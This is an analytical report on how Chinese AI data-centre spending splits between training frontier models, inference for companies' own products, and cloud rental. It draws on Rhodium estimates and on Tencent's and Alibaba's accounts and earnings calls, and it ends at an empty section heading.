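# How Much of China's AI Capital Spending Goes to Training Frontier Models, and How Much to Inference and Cloud Services

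## The question and the terms it needs

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised chips, with the power, cooling and networking that keep them running. Chinese technology companies, telecom operators and data-centre landlords are building these sites quickly. The machines inside can help develop a new AI model, answer people's questions using an existing one, pick the next video or advertisement in an app, or be rented to outside customers. Almost no Chinese company publishes how it divides its machines among these jobs. The question is how much of each yuan spent on Chinese AI data centres goes to building frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the best available capability when they are made.

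Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings. A company deducts this cost from its profit over several years as depreciation. It deducts operating expenses, which include most short-term rent and cloud fees, in the period when it uses what it paid for. If one company buys a thousand chips and another rents a thousand, they may do the same work with them, but only the buyer reports capital spending.

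*Examining China's AI Financing*, a September 2026 study by the US research firm Rhodium Group, forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI infrastructure will reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, 103% more than in 2025, and pass 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027. Rhodium puts the Chinese build-out at 15–20% of the American one, which it estimates at about $800 billion. The rating agency Moody's expects a similar Chinese total of $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global. Moody's figure covers all capital spending by leading technology companies, whereas Rhodium's covers only AI spending but includes the telecom carriers. The gap with the United States has narrowed since 2025, when American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones, according to an earlier Rhodium estimate cited by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute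 for emerging economies.

Rhodium surveyed thirteen companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers. The others are the equipment maker Huawei; the state carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom; the model developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai); and the data-centre landlords GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei. The survey excludes ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, although Rhodium names ByteDance's enlarged spending plan as the biggest contributor to this year's growth. The company that pays for a data centre often doesn't decide how the chips in it are used. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of China's delivered data-centre capacity and rents nearly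 all of that space, and that the state carriers own about a third of the national total.

People ask about the split because they read it as a sign of what the money is for. Some see a total this large as a drive for the most capable AI. In a debate staged in early 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* has an invented believer in this view cite Alibaba's pledge of more than 380 billion yuan over three years. The believer also cites a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, that the company's ultimate goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Others see spending that goes mostly to inference as ordinary commercial deployment. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes American data-centre spending as a race to AGI and Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical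 products, with Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions. Alibaba's pledge alone is interpreted both ways. Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* argues that Wu is a believer, while the editor's introduction gives more weight to Alibaba's cloud growth and the mood of the capital markets.

### How training and inference use the hardware

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that software uses to predict text one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of one, and companies measure and bill the use of their models in tokens. In training, the developer sets the weights by feeding large batches of text through the model, measuring how wrong its predictions are, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, whether from paying customers, free users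 or the company's own staff.

Training and inference make different demands on a chip. Training processes many tokens at once, which keeps the processors busy, so their arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. A frontier model is far too big for one chip, so training also needs fast links between many chips for weeks at a time. Inference has two phases, which *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) treats separately. In the first, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, much as it would in training. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip must fetch the weights from memory again, but it does comparatively little arithmetic with them. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data between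 its memory and its processors, therefore usually limits how fast decode runs.

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, make this precise with the roofline model. In this model, a chip's attainable speed is the smaller of its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of calculations it performs on each byte it fetches. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes when each weight takes two bytes. A hypothetical chip that could hold the whole model and had a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second would need 35 milliseconds to read the weights once. It could therefore write at most about 29 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its processors were. Serving many users together spreads each reading of the weights over many answers, but every conversation also has its own key-value cache, a working store that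 the chip must reread for each new token. Patel and Singh calculate that a conversation of 128,000 tokens with the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 needs a cache of about 43 gigabytes.

These differences affect which chips a buyer prefers for each job, but graphics processors (GPUs), the most common AI chips, do both. Ma and Patterson wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU solely for language-model inference. Owners can also move machines between jobs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate that adds up workloads rather than chips, describes a training cluster as running at full capacity for weeks or months, then sitting idle or switching to inference until the next run.

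Not all training is for frontier models, either. Chinese companies also train image and video generators, and they run simulations to develop self-driving cars. Frontier models are expensive to train, and cost keeps some ambitious developers from training the largest ones. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". The share of machines used to develop models of any kind is thus an upper limit on the share used to develop frontier models.

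### Five uses in place of two

For a question about money, it is better to divide computing into five uses than into just training and inference. The five are final training runs, other research compute, inference for a company's own products, paid model access, and raw capacity that outside customers rent.

A final training run is the computation that produces a released model. It includes pre-training, on a huge amount of general data, and post-training, which then teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers also use chips for smaller trial runs, for generating artificial training data, for runs that fail and for models they never release. Research compute is the total of these uses and final runs. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the three companies they examined,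 spent most of their research computing money on something other than final runs. A figure for the cost of training a particular model can therefore leave out most of what the developer spent on developing it.

This report classifies computation by its purpose rather than by the operation the chip performs. When a developer has a model write training material for its successor, or attempt thousands of problems so that the successful attempts can guide further tuning, the chips are technically performing inference. The work still counts as research compute, because no user is waiting for the answer and the result is a better model.

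Inference for a company's own products includes chatbots such as Doubao and, less obviously, the systems that rank videos and goods around the clock on Douyin, Taobao, Kuaishou and Pinduoduo. Such systems can use a large share of a company's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports outside estimates that Meta's was split about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems in mid-2025. This internal use brings in no cloud revenue. *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cites the investment bank Jefferies, which argues that Tencent and Alibaba can recover their AI spending through more clicks on advertisements, more purchases from shopping recommendations and lower internal development costs. Rhodium's finding, reported by Stan, that revenue from AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's capital spending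 does not count these gains.

Paid model access means that a customer sends text to the company's model and pays for the answer, usually by the token. A customer who rents raw capacity gets the use of the chips and decides what to run on them. Companies tend to report both as "cloud" in their accounts. Google, for example, says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI notes that this half includes both business customers' use of Gemini models and capacity for outside customers' work.

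### Why cloud revenue does not measure inference

Imagine a company with exactly 100 AI chips, all busy, which uses them as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Use | Chips | Brings in cloud revenue | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 4 | No | Model development |
| Other research compute | 16 | No | Model development |
| Inference for its own chatbot, advertising and recommendations | 35 | No | Inference |
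| Paid access to its models | 15 | Yes | Inference |
| Capacity rented to a start-up that trains its own model | 18 | Yes | Model development |
| Capacity rented to a bank that runs a customer-service chatbot | 12 | Yes | Inference |

Cloud revenue comes from 45 of the chips, and 62 do inference. Only 27 do both, 15 for paid model access and 12 for the bank. The start-up's 18 chips earn cloud revenue without doing inference for users, and the other 35 inference chips run the company's own products, which bring in no cloud revenue. An analyst who assumed that every cloud customer runs finished models would report 80 chips for inference and 20 for development, instead of the correct 62 and 38.

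The answer to the yuan question also depends on what we count as building frontier models. If we count only the company's own final training runs, the share is 4 chips in 100. Adding the rest of its research raises that to 20, and adding the start-up's training raises it to 38, assuming all those projects aim at the frontier.

MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research computing, according to Denain and Wu, and Rhodium Group describes the model developers as major consumers of the hyperscalers' AI computing. So part of what Alibaba or Tencent spends on chips can go into training another company's model. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that some Chinese training also takes place on rented chips abroad. In those cases, the owner of the foreign data centre bears the capital cost.

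### Money, chips and working time

The split can also depend on the unit. The original question is about money, but part of each yuan goes to buildings and power equipment that serve every use at once. Counting chips avoids that problem, but chips differ greatly in speed. Analysts often convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic speed. This measure leaves out memory bandwidth, so it fits training better than decode.

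The third unit is work done, which depends on utilization, the share of available time in which the chips do something useful. ChinaTalk assumes 55% for chips that serve users, since demand drops at night and operators keep some capacity in reserve, and 80% for training chips during a run. If a company assigned half its chips to each job, training would account for 59% of the busy time while a run was under way. ChinaTalk also assumes that training clusters are active for only about four months a year. If they stood idle for the other eight, training's share of the year's busy time would fall to about 33%, even though half the chips would still be assigned to it. During experiments, chips also wait between trials and jobs fail, so, as Denain and Wu caution, a given sum spent on research may buy fewer calculations than the same sum spent on a final run.

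The shares also change over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing in 2025 at roughly half research and training and half inference. Research and training had a higher share the year before. OpenAI's total capacity roughly quadrupled over those twelve months, so the computing it used for research and training grew considerably even as that share fell.

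## What reported capital spending includes and what revenue can explain

Rhodium's forecast of 932 billion yuan for 2026 builds on the spending plans of China's large technology and telecom companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded and publish accounts every quarter. ByteDance is private and doesn't publish accounts, so outsiders know its budget only from unnamed sources in news reports.

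Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports capital spending of 67.7 billion yuan for April to June, up from 38.7 billion a year earlier. 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), a notice on a Chinese financial news site, reports 50.5 billion for July to September, up from 31.5 billion a year earlier. Alibaba gave similar reasons for both increases: more computing capacity, extra general-purpose processors (CPUs) for AI agents, the timing of its orders, and more expensive chip components, which raise spending without adding capacity.

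Tencent's spending has grown faster. Its third-quarter results announcement reported capital spending of 81.4 billion yuan for July to September 2026, more than six times the 13.0 billion of a year earlier. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion, according to *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026), an article from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Part of that growth reflects low spending in 2025, when, as Rhodium Group notes, Tencent had trouble getting AI chips.

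Rhodium puts the combined capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at 208 billion yuan for the first half of 2026. Subtracting Tencent's spending for the half year and Alibaba's for the second quarter leaves about 56 billion yuan for Alibaba's first quarter and Baidu's half year together. Baidu is therefore the smallest spender of the three.

| Company | Period | Capital spending (billion yuan) | A year earlier | Basis |
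|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | April–June 2026 | 67.7 | 38.7 | Company results |
| Alibaba | July–September 2026 | 50.5 | 31.5 | Company results |
| Tencent | January–June 2026 | 84.7 | 46.6 | Company results, by subtraction |
| Tencent | July–September 2026 | 81.4 | 13.0 | Company results |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | January–June 2026 | 208 | – | Rhodium's total |
| ByteDance | 2026, first plan | 160 | 150 | Leak |
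| ByteDance | 2026, raised plan | Over 200 | 150 | Leak |
| ByteDance | 2026, under discussion | Up to about 470 | – | Leak |

### ByteDance's leaked budgets

The first leak appeared in the Financial Times in December 2025. According to *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026* (Zhang and Xing, 2025), two people familiar with the matter said that ByteDance had a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan in 2026, after 150 billion in 2025. The South China Morning Post later reported a plan of more than 200 billion. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* attributes the increase partly to the company's ambitions and partly to the rising price of memory chips. In May 2026, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) described talks about a budget of up to $70 billion, or roughly 470 billion yuan.

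The first two figures were plans, while the third was the top of a range that executives were still discussing. The figures may also count different things. Bloomberg's sources described $70 billion as more than double the 2025 figure, but it would be about three times 150 billion yuan, so they may have used a broader count for 2025. The lowest and highest figures differ by some 310 billion yuan, equal to a third of Rhodium's national total, so any estimate of how China divides its AI spending depends heavily on this company's uncertain budget.

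The first leak also gave a breakdown that the listed companies don't offer. ByteDance set aside 85 billion of the 160 billion yuan, or 53%, for AI processors. The other 75 billion would have to cover everything else, which for a data-centre operator normally means ordinary servers, networking, storage, power equipment and buildings. The breakdown is by what ByteDance buys, so it doesn't separate training from inference. The sources said the processors were for developing "AI models and applications", which covers both.

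### What the line contains and what escapes it

Tencent defines its capital spending as mainly investment in computer equipment, parts and software, data centres, land-use rights, office parks and intellectual property other than media content. Its total therefore includes new office buildings as well as AI servers. Alibaba also reports one figure for the whole group, which runs supermarkets and a delivery business as well as a cloud business. AI is clearly the main reason both totals have grown recently, but neither measures spending on AI chips alone.

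Accountants classify a machine's depreciation by what the machine is used for. Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026) attributes part of the growth in research and development expenses to depreciation on AI investments, which is mostly a cost of developing models and products. For the latest quarter, it cites AI-related operating costs, mostly the cost of running those models and products, and the cost of short dramas as reasons for a fall in advertising gross margin from 57% to 52%. An outsider who knew how much AI depreciation fell under each heading could fairly estimate the split between developing and running models, at least for the machines Tencent owns.

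A company can buy chips, rent them by the month, sign a long lease, or pay in advance for future capacity, and each method affects its accounts differently.

| How a company gets the chips | Effect on reported capital spending | When the cost reduces profit | Where the cash payment appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys them | Full price on delivery | Over several years, as depreciation | Payments for capital spending |
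| Rents them month by month | None | As it uses them | Operating cash flow |
| Pays in advance for future capacity | None | As it uses the capacity | Operating cash flow, all at once |
| Signs a long lease that works like a purchase on credit (a finance lease) | Depends on the company's definition | Over the life of the lease or the machine | Mostly repayment of lease debt |

Zhang and Xing report that ByteDance spends billions of dollars on leased data centres abroad, partly to train models, and that companies usually record such leases as operating expenses. So some of ByteDance's training spending falls outside its capital budget.

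Long leases matter less, at least at Tencent. In the third quarter of 2026, the company recorded 1.7 billion yuan of depreciation on all leased assets, including offices, compared with 12.0 billion on property and equipment it owns. Depreciation on leased assets rose by only 0.2 billion yuan from a year earlier. If Tencent is renting far more computing than before, most of the increase must be under contracts that accountants treat as services.

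### Tencent's third quarter, reconciled

Reports give three different figures for Tencent's spending between July and September 2026, all of them correct: capital spending of 81.4 billion yuan, payments of 65.1 billion and payments of 63.6 billion. None of these includes a further 86 billion yuan of computing costs.

The 81.4 billion is an accrual figure, which counts assets when Tencent receives them or becomes liable to pay for them. The 65.1 billion is the cash Tencent paid for capital items during those three months. A server that arrives in September on 60-day terms counts toward the third quarter's capital spending and the fourth quarter's payments. A year earlier, the gap ran in the opposite direction, with capital spending of 13.0 billion and payments of 20 billion. Tencent's managers attributed that gap to the timing of server purchases and typical payment terms of 60 days, according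 to iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*. Payments can exceed capital spending when purchases are shrinking, because the company is still paying for the previous quarter's larger orders. In 2026, Tencent's purchases grew so fast that payments fell 16.3 billion yuan behind capital spending.

The 63.6 billion comes from Tencent's chief financial officer, who told analysts on the November earnings call that payments for "operating" capital spending had risen 257%. The 63.6 billion is 1.5 billion less than total payments, and the word "operating" suggests that the difference went to things such as land and offices rather than servers.

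To find the 86 billion, we have to look at Tencent's cash flow, which 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) sets out from the results:

| Item, July–September 2026 | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Cash from operating activities | 2.6 |
| Payments for capital spending | −65.1 |
| Payments for media content | −4.6 |
| Payments on leases | −2.0 |
| Free cash flow | −69.1 |
| Free cash flow without advance payments for computing | +16.9 |

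The last two lines differ by 86.0 billion yuan, the amount Tencent paid in advance for computing. 凤凰网 calculates the same figure. The first line already subtracts these payments. Without them, Tencent's operations would have brought in about 88.6 billion yuan instead of 2.6 billion.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the second quarter, when Rhodium found about 51 billion yuan of AI-related advance payments in Tencent's operating cash flow. Rhodium put capital spending for that quarter at 59 billion yuan, while Tencent reported 52.8 billion, possibly because Rhodium used cash payments. Over the two quarters, Tencent paid about 137 billion yuan in advance for computing and reported 134 billion of capital spending, so the reported figure leaves out about half of the combined total.

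Tencent recorded the advance payments in operating cash flow, which fits rented capacity better than purchased machines, because companies normally record payments for equipment they will own as investment. Tencent's managers also spoke of long-term contracts. According to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, chief strategy officer James Mitchell said that the payments had been abnormally high, that the contracts were now in place, and that the outflow would shrink and might reverse in some quarters. Tencent listed four purposes for the payments: upgrading its Hy series of models, inference for its office agent WorkBuddy, AI features across its products, and demand from cloud customers. It gave no amount for any of them.

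The advance payments also matter for the national total, but they can't simply be added to it. If Tencent rents from a Chinese data-centre owner, the total may already include the owner's purchase of the chips, so adding Tencent's payment could count the same chips twice. If Tencent rents abroad, the chips aren't counted in Chinese capital spending. Until Tencent names its suppliers, the 137 billion can't be assigned to either case.

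Little of this spending has been charged against Tencent's profit so far. If everything in the third quarter's 81.4 billion yuan lasted five years, depreciation would rise by about 4.1 billion yuan a quarter, on top of the present 12.0 billion. This year's purchases will therefore appear in Tencent's costs gradually, over the rest of the decade, but they appear in its cash-flow statement immediately.

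### Rhodium's revenue comparison

Capital spending that revenue can't account for isn't necessarily the cost of building better models. Rhodium's comparison seems open to that reading, because we might expect revenue to account for spending on data centres built to serve customers. Rhodium puts the annualized revenue of China's AI models (a recent month's or quarter's sales, scaled up to a year) at $10.7 billion, according to Stan. That is 7.7% of the $139 billion in capital spending.

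鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Rhodium's report, attributes the $10.7 billion to seven developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, the video company Kuaishou, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax. ByteDance accounts for about $4 billion, Alibaba for $2.4 billion and Zhipu for $1.6 billion. The figures date from different months between March and August 2026, which matters because revenue can change quickly in this market. Zhipu's annualized revenue rose about twentyfold between January and August.

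The spending and revenue figures cover different companies and products. The spending includes Tencent, Baidu, the telecom carriers and data-centre landlords, but the revenue does not. The revenue is for the use of models, while a large part of the spending goes on capacity that companies rent out by the machine or use to rank videos and place advertisements. A year's purchases will also be used for several years, so one year's revenue is a poor match for their full cost. Spread evenly over five years, the $139 billion of spending comes to about $28 billion a year, and the $10.7 billion of revenue is 38% of that. The developers would still have to pay for electricity, staff and older machines out of the same revenue, so the gap is real, but it is much narrower than the 7.7% ratio of revenue to the full year's spending suggests.

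Chinese developers with low revenue could still be running a lot of inference. Rhodium found that most Chinese frontier models cost about $0.04 to $0.50 per task, compared with $2 to $4 for the top Claude models. Unless the Chinese models need proportionately less computing, each dollar of revenue in China pays for much more of it. Gross margins of about 26% at Zhipu and 18% at MiniMax in the first half of 2026 are consistent with this.

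### How much equipment could Alibaba's AI revenue pay for?

Alibaba allows a better test because it reports both its capital spending and its revenue from what it calls AI-related products. That revenue was 17.9 billion yuan in the September quarter, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Annualized, that is about $10.7 billion, which happens to match Rhodium's figure for the model revenue of all seven developers, though the two measure different things. Rhodium credits Alibaba with $2.4 billion of model revenue, and most of the difference is presumably computing capacity and other AI services sold through its cloud.

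We can ask how much equipment this revenue could support. Part of every yuan of sales has to cover the wear on the machines that earned it, and the rest pays for electricity, staff, bandwidth and profit. If we know that part, and how long the machines last, then:

*assets supported = quarterly revenue × share that covers depreciation × number of quarters the machines last*

Alibaba doesn't publish the share, so we assume it is 40%. We also assume a life of five years, or 20 quarters, which gives 17.9 × 0.40 × 20, or about 143 billion yuan.

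Alibaba's capital spending was 118 billion yuan in the June and September quarters of 2026, and 188 billion with the same two quarters of 2025 included. This total understates what Alibaba has built because it omits the six months in between and all earlier spending. On these numbers, revenue from AI products explains about three-quarters of the 188 billion and leaves 45 billion unexplained.

The remainder is very sensitive to the assumptions, as the supported assets (in billions of yuan) show:

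| Share of revenue that covers depreciation | Machines last 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 72 | 90 | 107 |
| 40% | 115 | 143 | 172 |
| 55% | 158 | 197 | 236 |

The unexplained part of the 188 billion yuan of spending ranges from 116 billion yuan to below zero, depending on the assumptions. None of these assumptions is absurd. A business that mostly rents out chips might need more than half of its revenue to cover depreciation, while one that sells model access using some rented machines might need much less. The life of an AI chip is also uncertain, because a chip that still works may earn very little once faster ones arrive.

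Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said he expects AI computing to earn back its cost within three years, according to 饶, which allows a rough check on the 143 billion yuan figure. Alibaba's cloud and chip segment had an adjusted operating margin of about 14.5% in the September quarter. If AI products earn a similar margin, about 55% of their revenue would be left before depreciation, which is the assumed 40% for depreciation plus a profit of about 15%. That is 39 billion yuan a year, enough to repay 118 billion over three years, which is lower than 143 billion but similar. This result depends on the assumed 40% and on Wu's optimistic forecast.

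Changing the spending figure changes the answer just as easily. Not all of the 188 billion went to AI. If 70% did, the spending to account for would be 132 billion, and the revenue would support more than that. Including the two missing quarters would then raise the total again. An outsider using the same published accounts can conclude that a large part of the spending is unexplained by revenue, a small part, or none.

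### Why the remainder is not the cost of training

Even if the remainder really is 45 billion yuan, it would be a mistake to call it all training. In the first section's invented company, only 20 of the 55 chips that brought in no cloud revenue were used to develop the company's own models.

Alibaba has published one figure that suggests how large such internal use may be. By February 2026 its chip unit, T-Head, had shipped 470,000 AI chips, and more than 60% of them served outside customers through Alibaba Cloud, according to The National CIO Review's *Alibaba Details AI Push Alongside Stronger Cloud Growth*. That leaves up to 40% for Alibaba itself and any other use. On the strong assumption that all of Alibaba's recent spending was divided the same way, up to 75 billion of the 188 billion yuan would be for internal use. That could more than cover the whole remainder, but it would include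 Taobao's shopping recommendations and the free Qwen app as well as the laboratory that trains the Qwen models.

Alibaba reports its model laboratories and its AI applications as a single segment, which took in 4.4 billion yuan in the September quarter and lost 10.5 billion, compared with a loss of 3.4 billion a year earlier. Alibaba attributed the larger loss to greater investment in AI capabilities, which presumably includes training, and to the higher cost of inference for its Qwen app, but it reports no breakdown between them. As a free chatbot gains users, its inference costs add to the segment's loss without adding revenue, so the extra spending can be mistaken for research.

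Tencent's accounts also group a family of models with the services that run on them. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 68.1 billion yuan, or 83.3 billion excluding its new AI products. Those products, chiefly the Hy models, the chatbot Yuanbao, the coding tool CodeBuddy, WorkBuddy and the assistant Xiaowei, therefore cost 15.2 billion yuan more than they earned.

The advertising gains that Jefferies describes can also be large, and cloud and model revenue do not include them. Tencent's advertising revenue grew 19% in the third quarter, rising 6.8 billion yuan from a year earlier to 43.0 billion, and the company credits AI with improving ad targeting and content recommendation. Even a modest part of that increase would pay for many chips.

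Some capital spending goes to machines that aren't working yet. Chips may sit unused until a building is ready, a building may lack electricity, and a finished cluster may lack customers. Wu thinks, according to 饶, that capital spending has to come before the growth it is meant to produce. Alibaba is building for a much larger business than it has. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company still aims for $100 billion of cloud revenue from outside customers in 2030. Its whole cloud and chip segment, including sales to the rest of Alibaba, currently brings in about $36 billion a year. Some customers have also paid for service they have not yet received. An article on 东方财富网 notes that these advance payments softened the fall in Alibaba's free cash flow in the September quarter. Alibaba will record the money as revenue only when it delivers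 the service, so until then revenue cannot explain the spending on the machines behind it.

One quarter's growth shows how much the delay matters. Alibaba's AI product revenue was 12.4 billion yuan in the June quarter, which would have supported 99 billion yuan of equipment under the same 40% and five-year assumptions. By the September quarter, the equipment figure was 143 billion. Most of the 44 billion increase can't have come from equipment bought during those three months, because new machines take time to arrive, start running and attract customers. Equipment that would have counted as unexplained in June was earning money by September, so its place in the June remainder was not evidence that it was used for training.

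The remainder also leaves out some training, because the part of spending that revenue explains includes training by cloud customers. Alibaba said that AI laboratories' demand for both training and inference contributed to the growth of its AI products. Training on machines that a company rents, as ByteDance does abroad, is in neither part. The remainder is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for training.

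Managers can also change it without buying chips or switching any off. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent said it had enough GPUs for its own needs but that supply limited its sales to cloud customers. A year later, it reported that it had allocated more computing to paid model access and GPU rental. Its cloud revenue grew 35%, compared with 21% in the previous quarter, which Tencent attributed to the reallocation and to WorkBuddy.

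## What Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu say they use their computing for

Tencent could move computing toward cloud customers in 2026 because it had been holding computing back from them. Its managers explained that choice on quarterly earnings calls, where executives answer analysts' questions. Alibaba's managers also discuss how they use their computing on earnings calls, but in less detail. Baidu publishes some revenue figures by type of AI service. ByteDance, which has no listed shares, discloses very little.

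### Tencent puts its own models first

In November 2025, an analyst asked whether Tencent was investing too timidly in AI. "When AI chips are in short supply, we prioritize internal use," the company's president, Martin Lau, told analysts, as Sun reports in *Tencent Says It Has Sufficient GPUs for HunYuan Model Despite Chip Shortage*. This is how Tencent could have enough GPUs for its own needs while chips were scarce in China and its cloud business ran short. Earlier that year, Lau had said Tencent's stock of high-end chips would be enough to train several more generations of its models.

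By May 2026, Tencent was more specific about what "internal use" meant. In *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, chief strategy officer James Mitchell listed the services that Tencent had put ahead of its cloud business: the Hunyuan models, AI agents inside Weixin (the Chinese version of WeChat), the chatbot Yuanbao, advertising, games, and work tools WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy. Mitchell said that most large companies with a cloud business have one such flagship use for their GPUs. Tencent had several, and it could supply them all only because it had rented out so little capacity.

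In August, Lau ranked model training against the products, which Mitchell's list hadn't done. Tencent would use its new computing to build its own model, then for its applications, and then for rental, "in that order", according to *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On the same call, Mitchell described training bigger Hunyuan models as the "immediate primary use case" for capital spending in the coming months. An important second use was inference for WorkBuddy, which runs models from DeepSeek and others as well as Tencent's own. Tencent expected to have enough chips toward the end of the year, and would then rent out more GPUs and sell more model access.

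No other statement from the four companies puts model development so clearly ahead of everything else. But Mitchell was talking about new spending, not the machines Tencent already had, and about a few months in which Tencent was training Hunyuan 4, a larger model than its predecessor. The statement therefore doesn't show that most of the money for Tencent's computing goes to building models. Lau also divided capital spending into one part for existing businesses, such as games and advertising, and another for the new AI business. The order of priority seems to apply only to the second part, and Lau didn't give the size of either.

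An order of priority also doesn't tell us how much each use receives. Suppose a company always supplies its researchers first, its own products second and outside customers last. These invented cases all follow that rule:

| Case | Model development | Own products | Rental | Development's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips, modest research needs | 30 | 50 | 20 | 30% |
| 100 chips, large research needs | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
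| 200 chips, somewhat larger needs than in the first case | 45 | 75 | 80 | 23% |

The use with the lowest priority gets only the chips the others leave, so its share is small in a shortage and grows quickly when supply improves. Between the first case and the third, rental rises from 20% of the chips to 40%, even though the company's priorities stay the same and its researchers get 50% more chips.

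Lau also told analysts in August to think of the spending on the new AI business as a lump sum for 2026 and 2027. He described the computing for building models as closer to a fixed cost, which need not rise every year. He said Tencent would keep adding inference capacity only if it earned a good return. If Tencent follows that plan and its products succeed, training's share should fall after 2027. In November, according to Yicai Global, Lau said that the finished infrastructure could go on training new generations of models and generating tokens. Tencent could therefore shift the same machines between training and inference for years.

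### What Tencent tells investors

These statements are responses to investors' worries at the time. In November 2025, investors worried that Tencent was spending too little, and Lau stressed that it had enough chips. In August 2026, an analyst asked whether the spending would reduce earnings, and both executives stressed that Tencent could rent the machines out if its own plans failed. Lau said Tencent could already make a profit of more than 30% by reselling some computing it had ordered a couple of months earlier.

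That remark was meant to reassure shareholders, but it also makes the order of priority more believable. Managers who want to please investors have a reason to exaggerate rental, which brings in money at once. Lau and Mitchell instead said they were passing up that income to train a model whose returns were years away. Managers also have a reason to exaggerate their ambition, since a company that seems to be falling behind in AI can lose investors and researchers. The Chinese and American governments also listen to what managers say, because Beijing wants Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips and Washington decides which American chips they can have. Mitchell described the share of new computing going to Tencent's own models and applications as "a very substantial proportion", but it would be unwise to treat such a phrase as a measurement.

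Later events cast doubt on Tencent's claim that it had enough chips for its own needs. Zhang reports in *Tencent's First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion* that at a shareholders' meeting in May 2026, Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, compared its earlier position in AI to boarding a ship and then finding that it was leaking. By then Tencent had rebuilt its research team and training systems, and it kept the new team's first model, a preview of Hunyuan 3, small to test them. The older chips may well have been enough for models of that size, but they were evidently not enough for the larger models Tencent wanted next, because by August training was the first priority for its new spending.

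Tencent's results give more support to the claim that a computing shortage was holding back the cloud business. Its cloud revenue grew by a high-teens percentage in the first quarter of 2026, by a low-twenties percentage in the second and by 35% in the third, after the company gave cloud customers more computing. WorkBuddy also contributed, so rental doesn't explain all of the growth. Revenue from GPU rental was more than 30% higher than a year earlier, and revenue from paid model access more than doubled in a single quarter, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). Lau attributed the rise in rental partly to companies' growing need for inference, which suggests that many of the new renters run finished models rather than train their own.

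Tencent also released Hunyuan 4 in November, as promised, with more pre-training and post-training than the preview version. Tencent's research and development expenses rose from 22.6 billion yuan in the first quarter to 32.4 billion in the third. These expenses include salaries and work on products, so they don't measure how much computing the model took, but they are consistent with a large training effort in the months Mitchell was describing.

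Tencent's priorities among its own products have been less stable. Yuanbao was on Mitchell's list in May, but in November Lau said that the investment in it had fallen short of expectations and that Tencent had cut its spending. WorkBuddy took its place. Tencent's new AI products reduced operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter, 10.5 billion in the second and 15.2 billion in the third. Mitchell said that spending had shifted sharply from other products to WorkBuddy between the first and second quarters. Some of the money went to attracting users, so the growing losses don't show that Tencent used more computing of any kind.

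### Advertising and recommendation

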